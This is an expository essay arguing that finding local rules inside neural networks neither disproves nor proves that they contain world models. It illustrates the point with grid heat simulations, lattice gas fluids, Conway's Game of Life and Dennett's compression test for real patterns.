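# Every world model is built from local rules: does that answer the charge that neural networks are "just heuristics"?

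## The charge of "just heuristics" and the reply to it

In artificial intelligence research, a world model is an internal state or process that represents the parts of a domain and their relations, and that a system uses to produce its output. Researchers disagree about whether neural networks learn such models from data. Some have looked inside trained networks, found many small rules that each handle one part of the task, and concluded that the network has only heuristics and no world model. Heuristics are simple rules that are often right but do not by themselves carry out the correct procedure. A common reply is that this conclusion confuses two levels of description. A weather simulation also consists of small steps that each handle one part of the atmosphere, and together those steps model the weather.

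### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, where an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote down. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as layers of simple units, or "neurons", with a numerical weight on every connection between them. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation, and it serves as an input to the next layer. For a unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b,

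activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

Suppose both weights are 1, the bias is −1.5, and f turns every negative number into zero. If each input is either 0 or 1, the unit's activation is 0.5 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. So a single unit can carry out a rule of the form "if this and that, then signal".

Training sets the weights and biases. They usually start random, and an optimisation procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over millions or billions of examples, to reduce the network's error on its task. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model's basic task is next-token prediction. Given text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next, so after "To be or not to" the token "be" should get the highest probability. To generate longer text,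 the system appends a probable token and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens at each layer.

An older objection to language models is that they only predict tokens, since that is what engineers trained them to do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training objective for a complete description of what the system does. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, likewise point out that we can infer little from the training task about how a network performs it. The charge that networks are "just heuristics" is a better argument, because it rests on what people found when they looked inside the networks.

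### World models and heuristics

The idea of a world model is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, published in September 2025, traces the present use of the term to Craik.

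There is still no agreed definition of a world model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell collects several in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). One requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Another requires them to preserve the environment's causal structure, as far as the agent's tasks need it. The most demanding requires representations that mirror entities, relations and processes, affect behaviour, and do not take much work to use. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, emphasizes durability. A definition by Marcus, quoted in *AI and World Models* (2026), requires the representations to be "persistent, stable, updatable". Marcus writes in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* that such a model may leave out a great deal but has to be trustworthy.

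More recent overviews mostly do without a single definition. Safron, Levin and Klimaj, introducing the 2026 theme issue "World models in natural and artificial intelligence" of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*, don't adopt one, and they include causal, collective and even narrative forms of modelling. They leave open the old question of whether current systems learn what biological world models capture or owe their abilities to surface regularities. *World Models*, a survey from September 2026, uses the term for systems as different as driving simulators and neural weather forecasters. Those are whole systems that predict a future, whereas the dispute about heuristics is about whether there is a model inside a network whose job may be quite different.

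Much of the disagreement is about how much a model must be able to do. Jacob Andreas of MIT ranks models by the questions they can answer, and Mitchell illustrates his ranking with the solar system. At the bottom is a lookup table, which stores memorised answers to a fixed set of queries. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun but not where the planets will be tomorrow. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can show where they will be tomorrow but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. A gravitational simulator can show both. The definition at the head of this section includes a map, provided that the system uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is similarly permissive. It requires a representation of the current state of the world and leaves the effects of actions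 for later work.

The standard examples of heuristics come from networks that looked more competent than they were. Mitchell recalls a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. In its training data, photographs that included a ruler were more likely to show malignant lesions, and the network learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Another system seemed to play the video game Breakout skillfully, but its performance plummeted when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels.

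Heuristics and local rules are different. A local rule determines one small part of a system's next state from a few nearby or directly connected parts, and it can be exact. For example, "this domino falls if the one behind it falls against it" is a local rule, and it is correct for well-placed dominoes. The ruler rule is a heuristic because of how it relates to the task: rulers do not cause cancer. It would be a heuristic whether the network computed it in one place or across many.

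### The charge

The fullest statement of the charge is in Mitchell (2025), *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, which discusses a study of a small transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello. The investigators reported finding many independent decision rules, each confined to a small part of the board. Individual rules were sometimes wrong, and some contradicted others, but their sum was nearly always right. Mitchell writes that if the investigators' conjecture is correct, the network's internal picture of the game is "more like Ptolemy's epicycle model than a modern orrery". Ptolemy, a second-century astronomer, explained the wandering of the planets by having them move on small circles (epicycles) whose centres moved on larger ones, and his scheme predicted their positions tolerably well. Mitchell objects that the network's model is hard to query and tied to one version of the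 game, so it could not easily adapt to, say, a ten-by-ten board.

Quanta's article makes the charge more broadly, reporting that today's generative systems appear to learn "bags of heuristics", or "scores of disconnected rules of thumb", that do not cohere into a whole. It compares researchers looking for a world model to people who hope to find an elephant and come back with a bit of snake, a chunk of tree and some rope. According to the article, relying on such heuristics makes a system less robust. A language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan did very badly once researchers blocked one per cent of the streets.

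Quanta's statement is broader than Mitchell's. Mitchell hedges hers with an "if", notes similar findings for arithmetic and route planning, and concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still missing. She also thinks people probably use a mixture of models and heuristics. Quanta generalizes from a board game and a street map to generative AI as a whole.

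Researchers often treat algorithms and heuristics as alternatives. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, ask whether networks learn algorithms such as look-ahead or rely "purely on collections of simple heuristics". They found that the chess network Leela internally represents future optimal moves, and that its output depends on these representations in certain positions. This is evidence that at least one network doesn't rely purely on heuristics. The finding doesn't settle how many heuristics Leela also uses, or whether its look-ahead is itself made up of many small rules.

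### The level reply

People usually make the reply to this charge in a sentence or two. In full it goes as follows.

1. Every simulator that runs on a physical device proceeds by local steps.
2. No single one of these steps is a model of what the device simulates.
3. Some simulators are models all the same.
4. So finding local steps in a network does not show that the network has no model.

The claim about physical devices is hard to dispute. A processor changes a few bits at a time. A unit in a neural network may take input from thousands of others, which is more than "a few" suggests, but it takes input only from the units connected to it and sets only its own activation. Anyone who examines a network's workings will therefore find local steps, whatever the network does.

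The argument depends mostly on the premise that some simulators are models. A critic who rejects it would have to deny that weather programs and orreries are models, and presumably also whatever Craik thought we have in our heads, since neurons too respond to the cells connected to them. If some things that proceed by local steps are models, then proceeding by local steps cannot rule a model out. The argument does not strictly need the premise that no single step is a model, but that premise explains why the mistake is tempting, since someone who looks for the model by examining the steps one at a time will never find it.

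The orrery in Mitchell's own comparison is a train of gears, and each gear turns only because its neighbour pushes on it. Someone could build Ptolemy's epicycles out of gears too. Both models would then be made of local parts, so a lack of local parts can't be what makes the orrery the better one.

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, retell a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter about a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. The dominoes are laid out to test whether a number is prime. To enter 641, one stands 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, dominoes fall along one particular track. With 641 they never do. The local explanation is that no neighbouring domino fell against them, which is true but leaves unexplained why the neighbours didn't fall. A better explanation is that 641 is prime. Gupta and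 Pruthi use the case to argue that tracking the state of every domino would not amount to understanding the machine. The case supports the level reply equally well, because listing every fall and finding no arithmetic in any of them would not show that the machine does no arithmetic.

The reply draws on three ideas from philosophy and cognitive science. The neuroscientist David Marr held that an information-processing system can be described by the problem it solves, by its representations and procedure, or by the physical parts that carry out the procedure, and that a description of the parts cannot replace the other two. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every element. Functionalism, a position in the philosophy of mind, holds that what kind of state something is depends on its causal role, not on what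 it is made of.

### Why the stronger conclusion does not follow

The conclusion of the level reply is modest. It removes an objection. Sometimes people draw a stronger one, that since a world model always looks like a heap of local rules from close up, a network in which we find such a heap has a world model. This is a mistake, and the reason is already contained in the reply. If every physical device proceeds by local steps, then we were certain to find them, model or no model:

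P(local steps | model) = P(local steps | no model) = 1.

An observation that is equally probable on both hypotheses favours neither. The same fact that disarms the critic leaves the defender with nothing.

The units of a network with random weights multiply, add and pass on their results just as they will after training, but the network models nothing. Good performance doesn't establish that a system has a world model either. Li and colleagues imagine a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program never makes a mistake and runs by local steps like everything else, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

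Describing the whole system at a higher level and pointing to a world model there supports the stronger conclusion only if something constrains the description. Gupta and Pruthi warn that if we may choose the high-level states freely, we can fit a world model to any phenomenon, and the claim that a system has one becomes impossible to refute. The claim that "it is all heuristics" has the same weakness, because we can break any computation down into simple rules if we allow enough of them.

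The level reply also answers less of the charge than its defenders tend to suppose. Mitchell's case rests on more than locality. The Othello rules were also sometimes wrong, conflicted with one another, seemed to have no short description, and looked unlikely to carry over to a new board. None of these properties is common to every simulator, so each could count as evidence for the charge. Millière and Buckner think the Othello network appears to meet a minimal definition of a world model. For them, the open question is whether it meets a stricter definition that requires global coherence, and the findings about heuristics bear on that question. Li and colleagues consider it possible that many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the model explains some of the behaviour and the heuristics explain the rest.

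There are also findings that could support the claim that a network has a model. Beckmann and Queloz attach importance to compression. Some networks first memorise their training examples and much later, often quite suddenly, begin to get new ones right. Measures of the network's internal complexity rise during memorisation and fall as the network starts to get new examples right. It looks as though one general rule has replaced a store of separate cases. The rule still runs on units that multiply and add, as the memorised cases did, so the difference must lie in how the local steps fit together. What must be true of a set of local rules before describing the whole as a model adds anything to the list of rules?

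## Heat and fluids simulated on a grid

People who make the level reply usually have a physical simulator in mind, such as a weather program. Simpler simulators are small enough to work through by hand, and some of them fail. A rule for heat stops working when one number in it is too large, and a simulated gas flows wrongly on one kind of grid and correctly on another. The rules that fail are just as local as the rules that work, so locality cannot explain the difference.

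### Heat along a row of cells

Divide a metal bar into a row of cells, and let uᵢ be the temperature of cell i. At every time step each cell gets a new temperature, which depends only on its own temperature and those of its two neighbours:

new uᵢ = uᵢ + r(uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁).

The bracket is positive when the neighbours are on average warmer than the cell, and negative when they are cooler. The number r determines how much heat moves in one step. In suitable units, it is the time step divided by the square of the cell width. Lakoba, in *The Heat equation in one spatial dimension*, derives the rule by replacing the continuous rates of change in the heat equation, the standard law for how heat spreads, with differences between neighbouring cells and successive moments.

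Suppose one cell in a long row starts at 100 degrees and the rest start at 0. After one step with r = 0.25, the hot cell is at 100 + 0.25(0 − 200 + 0) = 50 degrees, and each of its neighbours is at 0 + 0.25(0 − 0 + 100) = 25. The table shows the five central cells over two steps, for r = 0.25 and r = 0.6.

| | r = 0.25 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 |
| Step 1 | 0, 25, 50, 25, 0 | 0, 60, −20, 60, 0 |
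| Step 2 | 6.25, 25, 37.5, 25, 6.25 | 36, −24, 76, −24, 36 |

The temperatures in every row add up to 100, because whatever one cell gains its neighbours lose. With r = 0.25 the heat spreads out as it would in a bar. With r = 0.6 the hottest cell drops to −20 in a single step, colder than anything in the bar at the start, which never happens when heat spreads by itself. The rule still involves only three cells and conserves the total, but it no longer models heat.

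Rearranging the rule makes the reason visible:

new uᵢ = r·uᵢ₋₁ + (1 − 2r)uᵢ + r·uᵢ₊₁.

The three weights add up to 1. If r is at most 1/2, none of them is negative, so the new temperature is a weighted average of the three old ones and cannot fall outside their range. If r is above 1/2, the cell's own temperature has a negative weight.

The same limit determines what happens to small errors. Imagine a ripple on top of the true temperatures that alternates from cell to cell: a, −a, a, −a. After one step a cell with the value a has the value a + r(−a − 2a − a) = (1 − 4r)a. With r = 0.25 the ripple vanishes at once. With r = 0.6 it flips sign and grows by a factor of 1.4 at every step, so a ripple of a hundredth of a degree exceeds eight degrees after twenty steps. Every other regular ripple changes by a factor between 1 − 4r and 1. No ripple can grow, therefore, if

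r ≤ 1/2.

This is the rule's stability condition. Lakoba connects it with accuracy through the Lax equivalence theorem, which applies to rules that match the equation more and more closely as their steps shrink. The results of such a rule converge on the true solution if and only if the rule is stable. With r fixed at a stable value, halving the cell width cuts the error to about a quarter but requires four times as many time steps.

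In *Approximations of diffusions*, Dewals and Geuzaine (2025) have their students test this on a triangular temperature profile over twenty intervals. The computation is stable at r = 0.46. At r = 0.54 it develops a sawtooth that repeats every two cells, as the theory predicts. They also work through an example by hand at r = 1, in which a single 1 in a row of zeros grows to 19 after four steps. They conclude that small errors in approximating the equation do not guarantee a solution close to the true one.

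### Particles on a square and a hexagonal grid

With fluids, we can compare two sets of rules that are both stable, one of which is still wrong. A lattice gas simulates a fluid with particles that hop from site to site on a grid and collide. Boghosian explains in *Lattice Gases and Cellular Automata* that the particles only have to behave like a fluid in large numbers, so each one does not have to behave like a real molecule.

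In the 1970s Jean Hardy, Yves Pomeau and Olivier de Pazzis built a lattice gas on a square grid, now known by their initials as HPP. A particle moves right, up, left or down, and no two particles at the same site may move in the same direction, so four bits describe a site completely. Every time step has two parts:

1. Collision. If exactly two particles meet head-on at a site, they leave at right angles to their old line of travel. All other particles pass through one another.
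2. Movement. Every particle hops to the next site in its direction.

Collisions never change the number of particles or their total momentum. Two equal particles moving in opposite directions have a total momentum of zero both before and after they turn. These are the right conservation laws for a fluid, and averaging over many particles gives equations similar to the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard laws of viscous flow. But the directions of the grid lines are special in these equations. Boghosian points out that the drag on an obstacle in this gas would depend on the obstacle's orientation relative to the grid.

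The problem is in the momentum flux, the rate at which moving particles carry momentum from place to place. Its formula contains sums, over all the directions in which particles can move, of four direction components multiplied together. A simple example of such a sum takes the cosine of the angle between the flow and each direction of particle movement, raises each cosine to the fourth power, and adds the results. On the square grid, this gives 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2 for a flow along a grid line, but 4 × 1/4 = 1 for a flow at 45 degrees. The gas therefore responds differently to the two flows, whereas a real fluid responds the same way in every direction.

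If particles can instead move in six directions, 60 degrees apart, a flow along one of these directions gives 1 + 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 2.25. A flow halfway between two of them gives 4 × 9/16 + 2 × 0 = 2.25, and so does a flow at any other angle. If the sum contained squares instead of fourth powers, even the square grid would give the same answer for every angle, so it is good enough for heat, whose equation needs only products of two components. Wolfram Science, the website of Stephen Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science*, states the general result that the square grid treats all directions alike for products of up to two components (leaving aside odd numbers of components, which cause no trouble), and the hexagonal grid for products of up to four.

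In 1986 Uriel Frisch, Brosl Hasslacher and Pomeau published the six-direction gas, known as FHP. When two particles meet head-on, they leave along one of the other two axes. FHP also needs a rule for three particles that meet at angles of 120 degrees to one another: each goes back the way it came. Without this rule, the number of particles moving one way along each axis minus the number moving the other way would never change. The gas would then have three conserved quantities. Momentum in a plane has only two independent components, so the gas would have a conservation law that no fluid has. The three-particle collision reverses all three differences among the colliding particles and leaves their total momentum at zero.

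At large scales, and at speeds low enough for the density to stay nearly constant, Boghosian gives the flow of the FHP gas as

∂u/∂t + g(ρ) u·∇u = −∇P + ν(ρ)∇²u,

where u is the velocity of the flow, P the pressure, ρ the density and ν the viscosity. These are the Navier–Stokes equations except for the factor g(ρ), which should be 1. The factor appears because the grid itself is at rest, so the gas behaves differently when it drifts past the grid, while a real fluid behaves the same at any steady speed. When the density is constant, g is constant too, and rescaling the velocity and the pressure removes it. *Cellular automaton fluids 1* (1986), in which Wolfram reached the result at about the same time, accordingly speaks of "slightly modified" Navier–Stokes equations.

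The relevant symmetry belongs to the whole set of directions, not to any single collision. No regular grid in three dimensions has enough of it, so Frisch and colleagues found a suitable grid in four dimensions, with 24 directions at every site, and projected it down to three.

The derivation from collisions to flow is approximate because it assumes that particles about to collide are statistically independent. Boghosian considers this unlikely to be true, especially in a dense gas. Simulation results are also noisy because they come from counting particles. In the early 1990s, most people who simulated ordinary fluids switched to a method that tracks average particle numbers directly.

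### Closure

The successful simulators and the failures share two easily seen properties. The same rule applies in every cell, so the description of a row of a million cells is no longer than that of a row of five. The rule can also be applied again to its own result, so enough steps reach any later time. Both properties hold for the failed examples, the heat rule with r = 0.6 and the HPP gas.

A third property is closure. A higher-level description has closure when its present state predicts its own future as well as the full low-level detail would. For example, we can forecast a fluid's flow from its present density and velocity without knowing where each particle is. *Lattice gas hydrodynamics in two and three dimensions* derives closed equations from the exact collision rules, for the densities of whatever the collisions conserve.

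Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a formal definition. Let X be the complete microscopic state of a system as it changes over time, and let Z be a coarser description that we can calculate from X. Then Z is closed if

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

for a future of any length. Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, and the vertical bar means "given that we already know". In words, once we know the macroscopic past, the microscopic past tells us nothing more about the macroscopic future.

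One of their examples is a gas in a container with two chambers. At each step the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, their number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. With 40 molecules, 30 of them in the first chamber, and q = 1/2, these probabilities are 0.375 and 0.125, whichever 30 molecules they are. The count is therefore closed, which means it can be simulated without simulating the molecules.

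Many coarse descriptions are not closed, even in a good simulator. For example, suppose we run the heat rule with r = 0.25, group the cells into pairs, and record only each pair's total. A pair has the same total whether the 100 is in its left cell or its right cell. But after one step, the next pair to the right has a total of 0 if the 100 was in the left cell and 25 if it was in the right, so the totals alone cannot predict it. The height of a regular temperature wave is a better choice. On a long row, such a wave keeps its shape and its height changes by a fixed factor at each step, so the present height determines every later one.

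The waves also show that closure alone does not make something a model of heat. With r = 0.6, each wave's height still determines its later height, but the shortest wave grows, whereas real heat flow would smooth it out. The HPP gas also has its own large-scale equations, but they are the wrong ones for a fluid. Rosas and colleagues note that any conserved quantity is closed, and so is pure noise. A simulator models a domain when its closed quantities correspond to quantities in the domain and follow at least approximately the same laws.

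Closure matters for control as well as for prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to causal closure, their term for when every microscopic difference that affects the future of Z is already a difference in Z. For example, setting the number of molecules in the first chamber gives as much control over later numbers as placing each molecule individually. This guarantee about control holds only if we can observe the whole microscopic system. A neural network running on a computer meets that condition, since researchers can record every activation. But the theory is hard to apply to large systems because it requires estimating very large sets of predictive states from data, and Rosas and colleagues leave efficient methods for this to future work.

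Rosas and colleagues do analyse one small type of neural network, the Hopfield network, which models how memories are recalled from partial cues. Its units switch on or off at each step, and the designer sets the weights between them so that the network stores certain patterns. Rosas and colleagues calculate how similar the network's present state is to each stored pattern. The input to any unit is a sum over the stored patterns, weighted by these similarities, so two states with the same similarities have the same probabilities for what comes next. The similarities are therefore closed, meaning that knowing the state of each unit would not improve a prediction of future similarities. No unit retrieves a memory by itself, but a description of the whole network in terms of memories can predict its own future. The level reply therefore holds for an actual neural network, although the designer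 built in its higher-level description.

Exact closure is a strict standard, and a lattice gas does not meet it. Random fluctuations at small scales affect the averages, so knowing the positions of the particles would improve a forecast of the flow a little. For large simulators, and presumably for trained networks, it is more useful to ask how much the low-level detail improves the forecast.

### One step and many steps

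*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, uses the difference between one step and a long run to classify AI systems. It calls a system a predictor if it has learned what happens in one step, with no guarantee about the result of chaining steps together. A simulator chains steps into runs that must stay usable over many steps, change in a stable and sensible way when someone alters an action or an assumption, and respect the laws of the domain.

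The heat rule with r = 0.25 qualifies as a simulator. It can run indefinitely, heating a different cell shifts the whole pattern accordingly, the total stays constant, and no temperature leaves its original range. With r = 0.6, the rule can predict single steps very well but is useless as a simulator. In one step, the heat equation shrinks a smooth hump of temperature spanning twenty cells to 0.9853 of its height, and the rule shrinks it to 0.9852. Tests of single steps on smooth profiles would therefore find almost nothing wrong. But the rounding errors of an ordinary computer, around the sixteenth decimal place, contain a trace of the alternating ripple. This trace grows by a factor of 1.4 per step and becomes larger than the hump after little more than a hundred steps.

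Chu and colleagues describe a simulator as using a predictor at every step. Even good evidence about single steps therefore does not settle whether the steps together form a simulator.

### Exact rules and separate guesses

Critics of the level reply can accept all of this and still object that the weather program is a persuasive example because its local rules are of a special kind. Some simulators have exact rules, such as a lattice gas, in which every collision conserves momentum. Others have errors of a known size that shrink as the grid gets finer. The heuristics that researchers report in neural networks look more like separate guesses. They have no grid that could be made finer to improve them, and no theorem connects them to the domain. If each step of a process is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance of a hundred steps without a mistake is only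 about 37 per cent.

This is a fair objection to any argument that moves directly from weather programs to neural networks. The simulators succeed because of certain properties, and someone would have to find those properties in the network too.

Despite this objection, a collection of imperfect rules could still be a model. The collision rules of a lattice gas are exact only for imaginary particles. They are false for water, whose molecules aren't limited to six directions and don't move in step with a common clock, but they still produce the right flow. Practical simulators also contain more ad hoc fixes than the comparison suggests. Boghosian mentions textbooks full of ways to patch unstable fluid simulations, such as adding an artificial viscosity that the real fluid doesn't have.

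Errors do not always build up. In the stable heat rule, the averaging in later steps shrinks the errors from earlier ones. A network's rules might correct one another in a similar way, with one rule outweighing another where the other is wrong. For the heat rule, a line of algebra shows whether errors grow or shrink. Nobody has an equivalent for the rules inside a large trained network, so researchers have to change the network's activity and observe whether the mistakes spread or disappear.

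## Gliders and a chess computer in the Game of Life

Each cell of the bar in the heat rule has a temperature, and each particle in the lattice gas carries momentum, so a critic could say that the local rules contained the model of heat or motion from the start. This is harder to say about the mathematician John Horton Conway's Game of Life. Its single rule determines only whether each cell is on or off, yet a large enough arrangement of these cells could play chess.

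In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) used the game to argue that a higher-level description can be true of a system governed entirely by one local rule. He was mainly interested in beliefs. Many philosophers thought beliefs must be either identifiable structures in the brain or fictions, and Dennett wanted a simple, uncontroversial example of something in between. The idea has since spread well beyond the philosophy of mind. A new volume on Dennett's paper covers physics, biological species, economics and the possibility of understanding in large neural networks, according to the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

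### The rule and the glider

Life runs on a grid of square cells, each of them ON or OFF. A cell has eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. At every step, the number of neighbours that are ON determines what happens to the cell:

- with two, it stays as it is;
- with three, it is ON at the next step;
- with any other number, it is OFF at the next step.

All cells update at the same time. The rule has no randomness and every cell's state is visible, so anyone can predict every later state exactly by applying the rule repeatedly.

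Many small patterns do very little. Four ON cells in a square never change, because each has three ON neighbours. Three in a row become three in a column, then a row again. The glider, a pattern of five cells, is more interesting (# marks a cell that is ON):

```
Start     Step 1    Step 2    Step 3    Step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
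# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

In the first step, the top cell and the left end of the bottom row each have only one ON neighbour, so they go OFF. The empty cells above that left end and below the middle of the row each have exactly three ON neighbours, so they come ON. Each later step also turns two cells OFF and two ON. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one to the right. After eight steps, it includes none of the cells it started with. Ladyman writes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that gliders "persist only structurally".

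No cell ever moves, but "the glider moves diagonally, one cell every four steps" is a correct and useful description. We can use it to predict at once that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells lower and 100 cells further right. To work this out from the rule, we would have to apply the rule 10,000 times, even if we updated only the 25 cells in and immediately around the glider.

The shortcut holds only if no other ON cells interfere with the glider. If one more cell is ON at the start, just below the middle of the bottom row, the next step produces seven cells in the shape of a U, and the glider is gone. The rule for gliders needs an exception for this case, which the rule for cells already covers.

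### From gliders to a chess player

An object called an eater destroys a glider in four steps. As William Poundstone explains in *The Recursive Universe*, which Dennett quotes, a bridge of ON cells forms between the two objects, then dies of overcrowding, removing part of each. The eater recovers, and the rest of the glider disappears.

With a catalogue of such parts, people can design larger machines without calculating what every cell will do. These parts are in principle enough to build a universal Turing machine, which can run any computer program. Streams of gliders can serve as its memory tape, and a huge assembly of eaters, gliders and other parts can read it. Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine with a universal Turing machine inside it would take about 10¹³ cells. If every cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and a viewer far enough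 away to see the whole pattern could not make out the gliders.

A universal Turing machine can run a chess program, so Dennett imagines one on the Life grid that plays chess against itself. We could describe this machine in four ways.

| Description | How to predict what happens next | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Apply the rule to every cell at every step | Nothing |
| Gliders and eaters | Follow the objects and work out their collisions | Stray cells break an object |
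| Turing machine | Follow the program and the symbols on the tape | Stray cells break the machine |
| Chess player | Work out a good move | The program chooses a poor move, or stray cells break the machine |

Each row of the table makes prediction easier than the row above it. Dennett compares working out White's most likely move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps, which would take around 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. The rows also differ in the errors their predictions can contain. If there are no stray cells, the Turing machine description has closure, since the present symbols and machine state determine all later ones, but the chess player description lacks it because two programs may choose different moves in the same position.

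Someone who examined the grid piece by piece would miss what the machine does, as with Hofstadter's dominoes. Dennett thinks that even seeing the whole configuration would almost certainly not help anyone who had no idea that a configuration could play chess. However, a grid of randomly chosen cells follows the same rule and does not play chess, so something besides the rule must make the chess description true of one grid and false of the other.

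### Frames of 900 dots

Dennett's reason comes from data compression. He printed six frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, his program alternated ten black dots with ten white dots, starting with black, to make a pattern of five black squares that Dennett calls bar code. The program also added random noise, in amounts that varied between frames.

A person can send someone a frame by listing the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits for any frame. If there is little noise, sending "bar code, except for dots 57, 88" and so on takes fewer bits. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if there is a description of them that is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

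Bedau and Humphreys (2008) reprint Dennett's paper in *Emergence*. Its frames A to F have noise rates of 25, 10, 25, 1, 33 and 50 per cent. Dennett reports that nobody can tell frame F from pure noise, so these rates must be the shares of dots that changed colour. If the program had instead given half the dots in frame F a random colour, only about a quarter would have changed, and the bars would still have been detectable.

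We can calculate roughly how much bar code saves. If each dot has the wrong colour with probability p, independently of the others, then the most efficient record of the wrong dots takes on average about

900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the binary entropy, which measures how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. It is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when both outcomes are equally likely.

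| Frame | Noise | Approximate bits | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 730 | 170 |
| E | 33% | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The sender also has to describe the bar code itself, which takes a few dozen bits. Using the bar code therefore barely shortens the message for frame E, and for frame F it makes the message slightly longer than the bit map. Ordinary compression software also saves less space as noise increases. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces six increasingly noisy checkerboards by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each file is 65 kilobytes uncompressed, and the compressed versions are 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes.

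Detecting a pattern can depend on using an efficient code. Identifying one dot among 900 by its number takes ten bits. Frame D has about nine wrong dots, so a list of their numbers takes about 90 bits. Frame B has about 90 wrong dots, so their list takes about 900 bits, as many as the bit map. Someone who knew only this method would conclude that frame B contains no pattern, although its bars are easy to see and a better code saves about half the bits.

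Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, points out that no general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest description. Finding one short description is enough to show that a pattern exists, but failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. Likewise, there may be a short description that generates all the rules inside a neural network even if investigators can't find it.

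Gładziejewski also provides an example, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. He compares descriptions by their total length,

total length = length of the model + length of the corrections,

and applies this to the string 0110111001101110. To keep the sums simple, he charges one bit per error and nothing for the instruction to repeat. "Repeat 01 eight times" then costs 2 + 10 = 12 bits, "repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 + 2 = 10, and the string itself costs 16. Of these three, the second is the best. But "repeat 01101110 twice" reproduces the string exactly and costs only 8.

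Dennett says in a footnote that a frame's name, such as the letter F, can replace its bit map only if the name belongs to a general system that could name any frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so a name in such a system can take 900 bits, just like the bit map. The letter F takes far fewer only because the receiver already has the picture. For the same reason, researchers who gave each internal state of a network its own label would not have found a pattern in the network.

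### Jones and Brown

Several patterns in the same data can pass the test. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones bets on plain bar code and expects many errors, as in frame E. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Brown's predictions take more work, but only 5 per cent are wrong. Both get rich by allowing for their errors when they choose which odds to accept.

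Brown says that Jones's pattern is a mere appearance. Jones replies that betting on an illusion would have left them broke, and that a simple system lets them place more bets. Dennett sides with neither. He thinks how much error to accept for simplicity depends on how dangerous errors are and how much calculation one can do.

We can also compare the two descriptions by length. Over 900 dots, it takes about 823 bits to record Jones's errors and 258 to record Brown's, so Brown's description is shorter if his additional rule takes fewer than 565 bits to state. In a longer series, the difference between the error records grows while the rule stays the same length. Brown's description will therefore eventually be shorter, although Jones's may still be more convenient.

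The dispute about neural networks can take the same form. Suppose a network answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions. One investigator thinks the network has a world model, predicts that it will always answer correctly, and is right 98 per cent of the time. Another uses a long list of heuristics to predict the network's answers, including some of its mistakes, and is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Recording the first investigator's errors takes about 1,410 bits, and recording the second's takes about 450. The heuristics therefore give the shorter total description if stating them takes less than about 960 bits more than stating the correct procedure. With 100,000 questions and the same error rates, that limit would be about 9,600 bits.

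If the network's mistakes are systematic, a long enough record of its behaviour will favour the heuristic description. That doesn't make the world-model description false. As long as the correct procedure is short, it still compresses the answers enormously, so it describes a real pattern by Dennett's test. Successful prediction therefore can't show that only one of the investigators is right. The most informative questions are those where the heuristic description predicts a mistake and the world-model description does not.

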